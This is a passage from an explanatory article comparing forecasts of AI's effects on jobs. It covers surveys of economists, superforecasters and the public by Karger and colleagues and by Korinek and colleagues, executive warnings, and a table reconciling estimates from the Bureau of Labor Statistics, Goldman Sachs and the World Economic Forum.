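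The firms that saw the estimates expected higher revenue and profits, but hardly any extra wage growth. German rules largely fix the fees for tax advice, so the extra revenue would have to come from clerks serving more clients. Clerks had been scarce for years, which makes the small expected wage increases more surprising.

These results may not carry over to other office work. Competition would force many firms to pass on savings through lower prices, and firms with plenty of applicants have less reason to keep clerks they no longer need. The surveyed firms answered before AI agents became common and were planning only a few years ahead.

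### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for numerical forecasts and the reasons behind them. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

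Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. A system met a description only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person doing the same work. The descriptions cover what AI can do but not how widely people use it.

| Pace of progress | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews as good as a capable doctoral student's; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
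| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; partly autonomous laboratories; taxis that drive anywhere people can | 47% |
| Rapid | Better than all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerks; research without supervision; robots that work in any home or factory | 14% |

Participants could not account for the AI systems released since February 2026. AI agents can now often finish programming tasks that take a person a day, so the slow scenario is probably less likely than economists thought.

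The next table gives the economists' median forecasts. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | 2025 | 2030, all things considered | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
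| Unemployed, as a share of the labour force | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

A participation rate of 55 percent in 2050 would be 7 points below the early 2026 level. Ageing and other trends account for part of that fall, since economists expect 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow. The remaining 4.2 points equal about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The economists were very unsure, and their typical 80 percent range for 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5 to 61 percent.

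Karger and colleagues' survey of economists implies a fall in employment under rapid progress similar to that in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, although unemployment is 6 percent in the survey and 11.9 percent in the scenario. In the survey, many of the people who lose work stop looking for it, so they aren't counted as unemployed. Combining the economists' medians for 2030 under rapid progress gives about 56 percent of adults in work, compared with 60 percent in 2025. That is a fall of roughly 7 percent, partly because of ageing. In the extreme scenario, the employed share of the workforce falls by about 8 percent.

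The larger disagreement is about growth. The economists expect 3.3 percent a year under rapid progress, while the economy grows by 15.4 percent in the last year of the extreme scenario. If the economists were right, the country would lose many jobs without gaining the income to pay for compensation. They attribute their low forecasts mainly to slow adoption, noting that electricity and computers took decades to visibly raise productivity. They also cite trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips.

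### Which occupations economists expect to grow

Karger and colleagues also showed each participant 10 of 43 occupation groups, chosen at random. Participants ranked the ten by expected change in employment from 2025 to 2030 and marked which would grow and which would shrink.

Economists were most likely to expect growth for personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the armed forces. They were least likely to expect it for general and keyboard clerks, other clerical staff, machine operators and assemblers. Most economists expected blue-collar groups to shrink, but they were about evenly split on white-collar groups or leaned towards growth. The ranking of occupations hardly changed under the assumption of rapid AI progress.

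This agrees with the wage models about clerks and care workers, and disagrees with the Anthropic model about much other physical work. Across broad sectors, the economists expected that under rapid progress, blue-collar work would fall from about 13 percent of the labour force to 8 percent by 2050, white-collar work would stay near 20 percent, and care and service work would grow to 57 percent. Their white-collar category is much narrower than the knowledge occupations. The rapid-progress scenario also includes capable robots, which Korinek and colleagues leave out.

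The ranking is weak evidence about any single group. Each of the 69 economists saw 10 of the 43 groups, so only about 16 rated each one, and two or three people could turn a majority into a minority. The ranking was also unrelated to the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. The economists may have thought demand and demographics would matter more than exposure over five years.

### Disagreement about effects rather than pace

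Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run job forecasts differ mostly because experts expect different effects from the same pace of AI progress. They split the variation in forecasts into two parts, one from the probabilities people gave to each pace of progress and one from what they expected at a given pace.

For example, suppose two economists both expect participation in 2050 to be 55 percent if progress is rapid and 59 percent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are 58.6 and 57.8 percent, less than a point apart. Now suppose both put the chance at 14 percent and still expect 59 percent otherwise, but one expects 45 percent under rapid progress and the other 61 percent. Their overall forecasts then differ by more than 2 points.

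Two economists could see AI reach every milestone in the rapid scenario and still disagree about employment, because they disagree about adoption, demand and new tasks, which tests of AI systems don't measure.

The sample is the main weakness of the study. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147, or 3 percent, finished the survey. Respondents were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' responses to correct for this. Only 2 of the 69 economists came from the researchers' list of well-known economists. Superforecasters have a record on events a year or so away, but nobody has a comparable record on forecasts as far ahead as 2050. The groups' forecasts were nevertheless similar. Superforecasters expected a participation rate of 54.6 percent in 2050 under rapid progress, almost the same as the economists' forecast.

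### Two ways to ask the public

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and asked about AI rather than about the economy. The answers to five questions became inputs to their model:

- *When will AI be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, from easier to harder?* The answers set the share of tasks affected.
- *How widely will people use AI?* This set diffusion.
- *How much more productive will AI make people?* This set the gain per task.
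- *Will AI replace workers or help them?* This set the automation share.
- *How long will a displaced worker need to find a new job?* This set how hard it is to move between occupations.

The researchers then ran the model with the median answers. It projected that knowledge employment in 2030 would be 4.2 percent lower and GDP about 8 percent higher, close to their substantial scenario.

Only 3,259 people, or 30 percent, answered every item. Those who finished may follow AI more closely than the rest, which could make their expectations either higher or lower.

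Combining the median answers to each question can also produce a view that few people hold. Suppose three people estimate the share of tasks affected at 50, 10 and 30 percent, and diffusion at 10, 50 and 30 percent. Both medians are 30 percent, so in the model people would use AI for 9 percent of their work, but two of the three gave answers that imply 5 percent. The survey questions also didn't cover new tasks, so respondents who expected AI to create many office jobs had no way to say so.

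The public answered very differently when Karger and colleagues asked directly about economic outcomes. The 401 respondents expected GDP growth of 2.4 percent a year to 2030 and a participation rate of 62 percent, hardly any change from today. An economy 8 percent larger by 2030 would need growth of about 4 percent a year. People may expect a lot from AI without working through the consequences, or they may have stayed close to the past figures that Karger and colleagues showed them. The samples also differed. I would not cite either result as "what the public expects" without quoting the question.

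### Warnings from executives

Heads of large companies have made the starkest statements. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years and said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that year that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became much richer. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, said that AI "will eliminate jobs".

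Amodei and Altman see new models before the public does, so they may be better judges of what AI will soon be able to do. Early access helps them less in predicting how employers and customers will respond, which is the question that divides Karger and colleagues' experts. Both also have a commercial interest in whether people think AI is powerful, though Amodei's warning may hurt Anthropic politically. Dimon buys AI and decides on hiring at a very large employer, but his statement includes no number or date.

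### Why the numbers are so far apart

| Estimate | By when | What it counts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: total jobs +3.5% | 2035 | Net change in all American jobs | Technology advances at its past pace, with full employment |
| Goldman Sachs: 7% of workers displaced | About ten years of wide adoption | Gross losses, before people find other work | AI replaces workers where it can do half their tasks |
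| World Economic Forum: 92 million jobs displaced, 170 million created | 2030 | Gross losses and gross gains worldwide | All major trends, including AI |
| Karger and colleagues' economists: 55% participation | 2050 | People working or looking for work | Rapid AI progress, to which they give 14% |
| Korinek and colleagues' survey: knowledge employment −4.2% | 2030 | Net change in one group of jobs | Median answers of US adults, run through a model |
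| Amodei: 10 to 20% unemployment | Within five years of 2025 | People without work who are looking for it | None stated |

Forecasts can count gross job losses or the net change in employment. The World Economic Forum's figures imply that 92 million jobs will disappear by 2030 but that there will be 78 million more jobs overall, so news reports could accurately describe either a loss or a gain. Goldman's estimate that 7 percent of workers would be displaced is also compatible with BLS's projection of more jobs in total, because most of those workers would have found new ones.

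If 7 percent of workers are displaced over ten years, that averages 0.7 percent a year, and retirements could absorb much of it. The same loss within two years would require mass layoffs in the most exposed occupations.

Economists forecast labor force participation of 55 percent if AI progress is rapid, and 58.3 percent when they take every possibility into account. The 55 percent figure alone makes them sound more pessimistic than they are, but it shows what they expect in the case that worries people most.

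These differences explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so Amodei's range implies 17 to 34 million unemployed by about 2030. Even under rapid progress, the economists' median implies about 10 million unemployed, plus several million who have stopped looking for work. Amodei expects employers to replace people soon after AI can do their work, while most of the economists expect that to take much longer.
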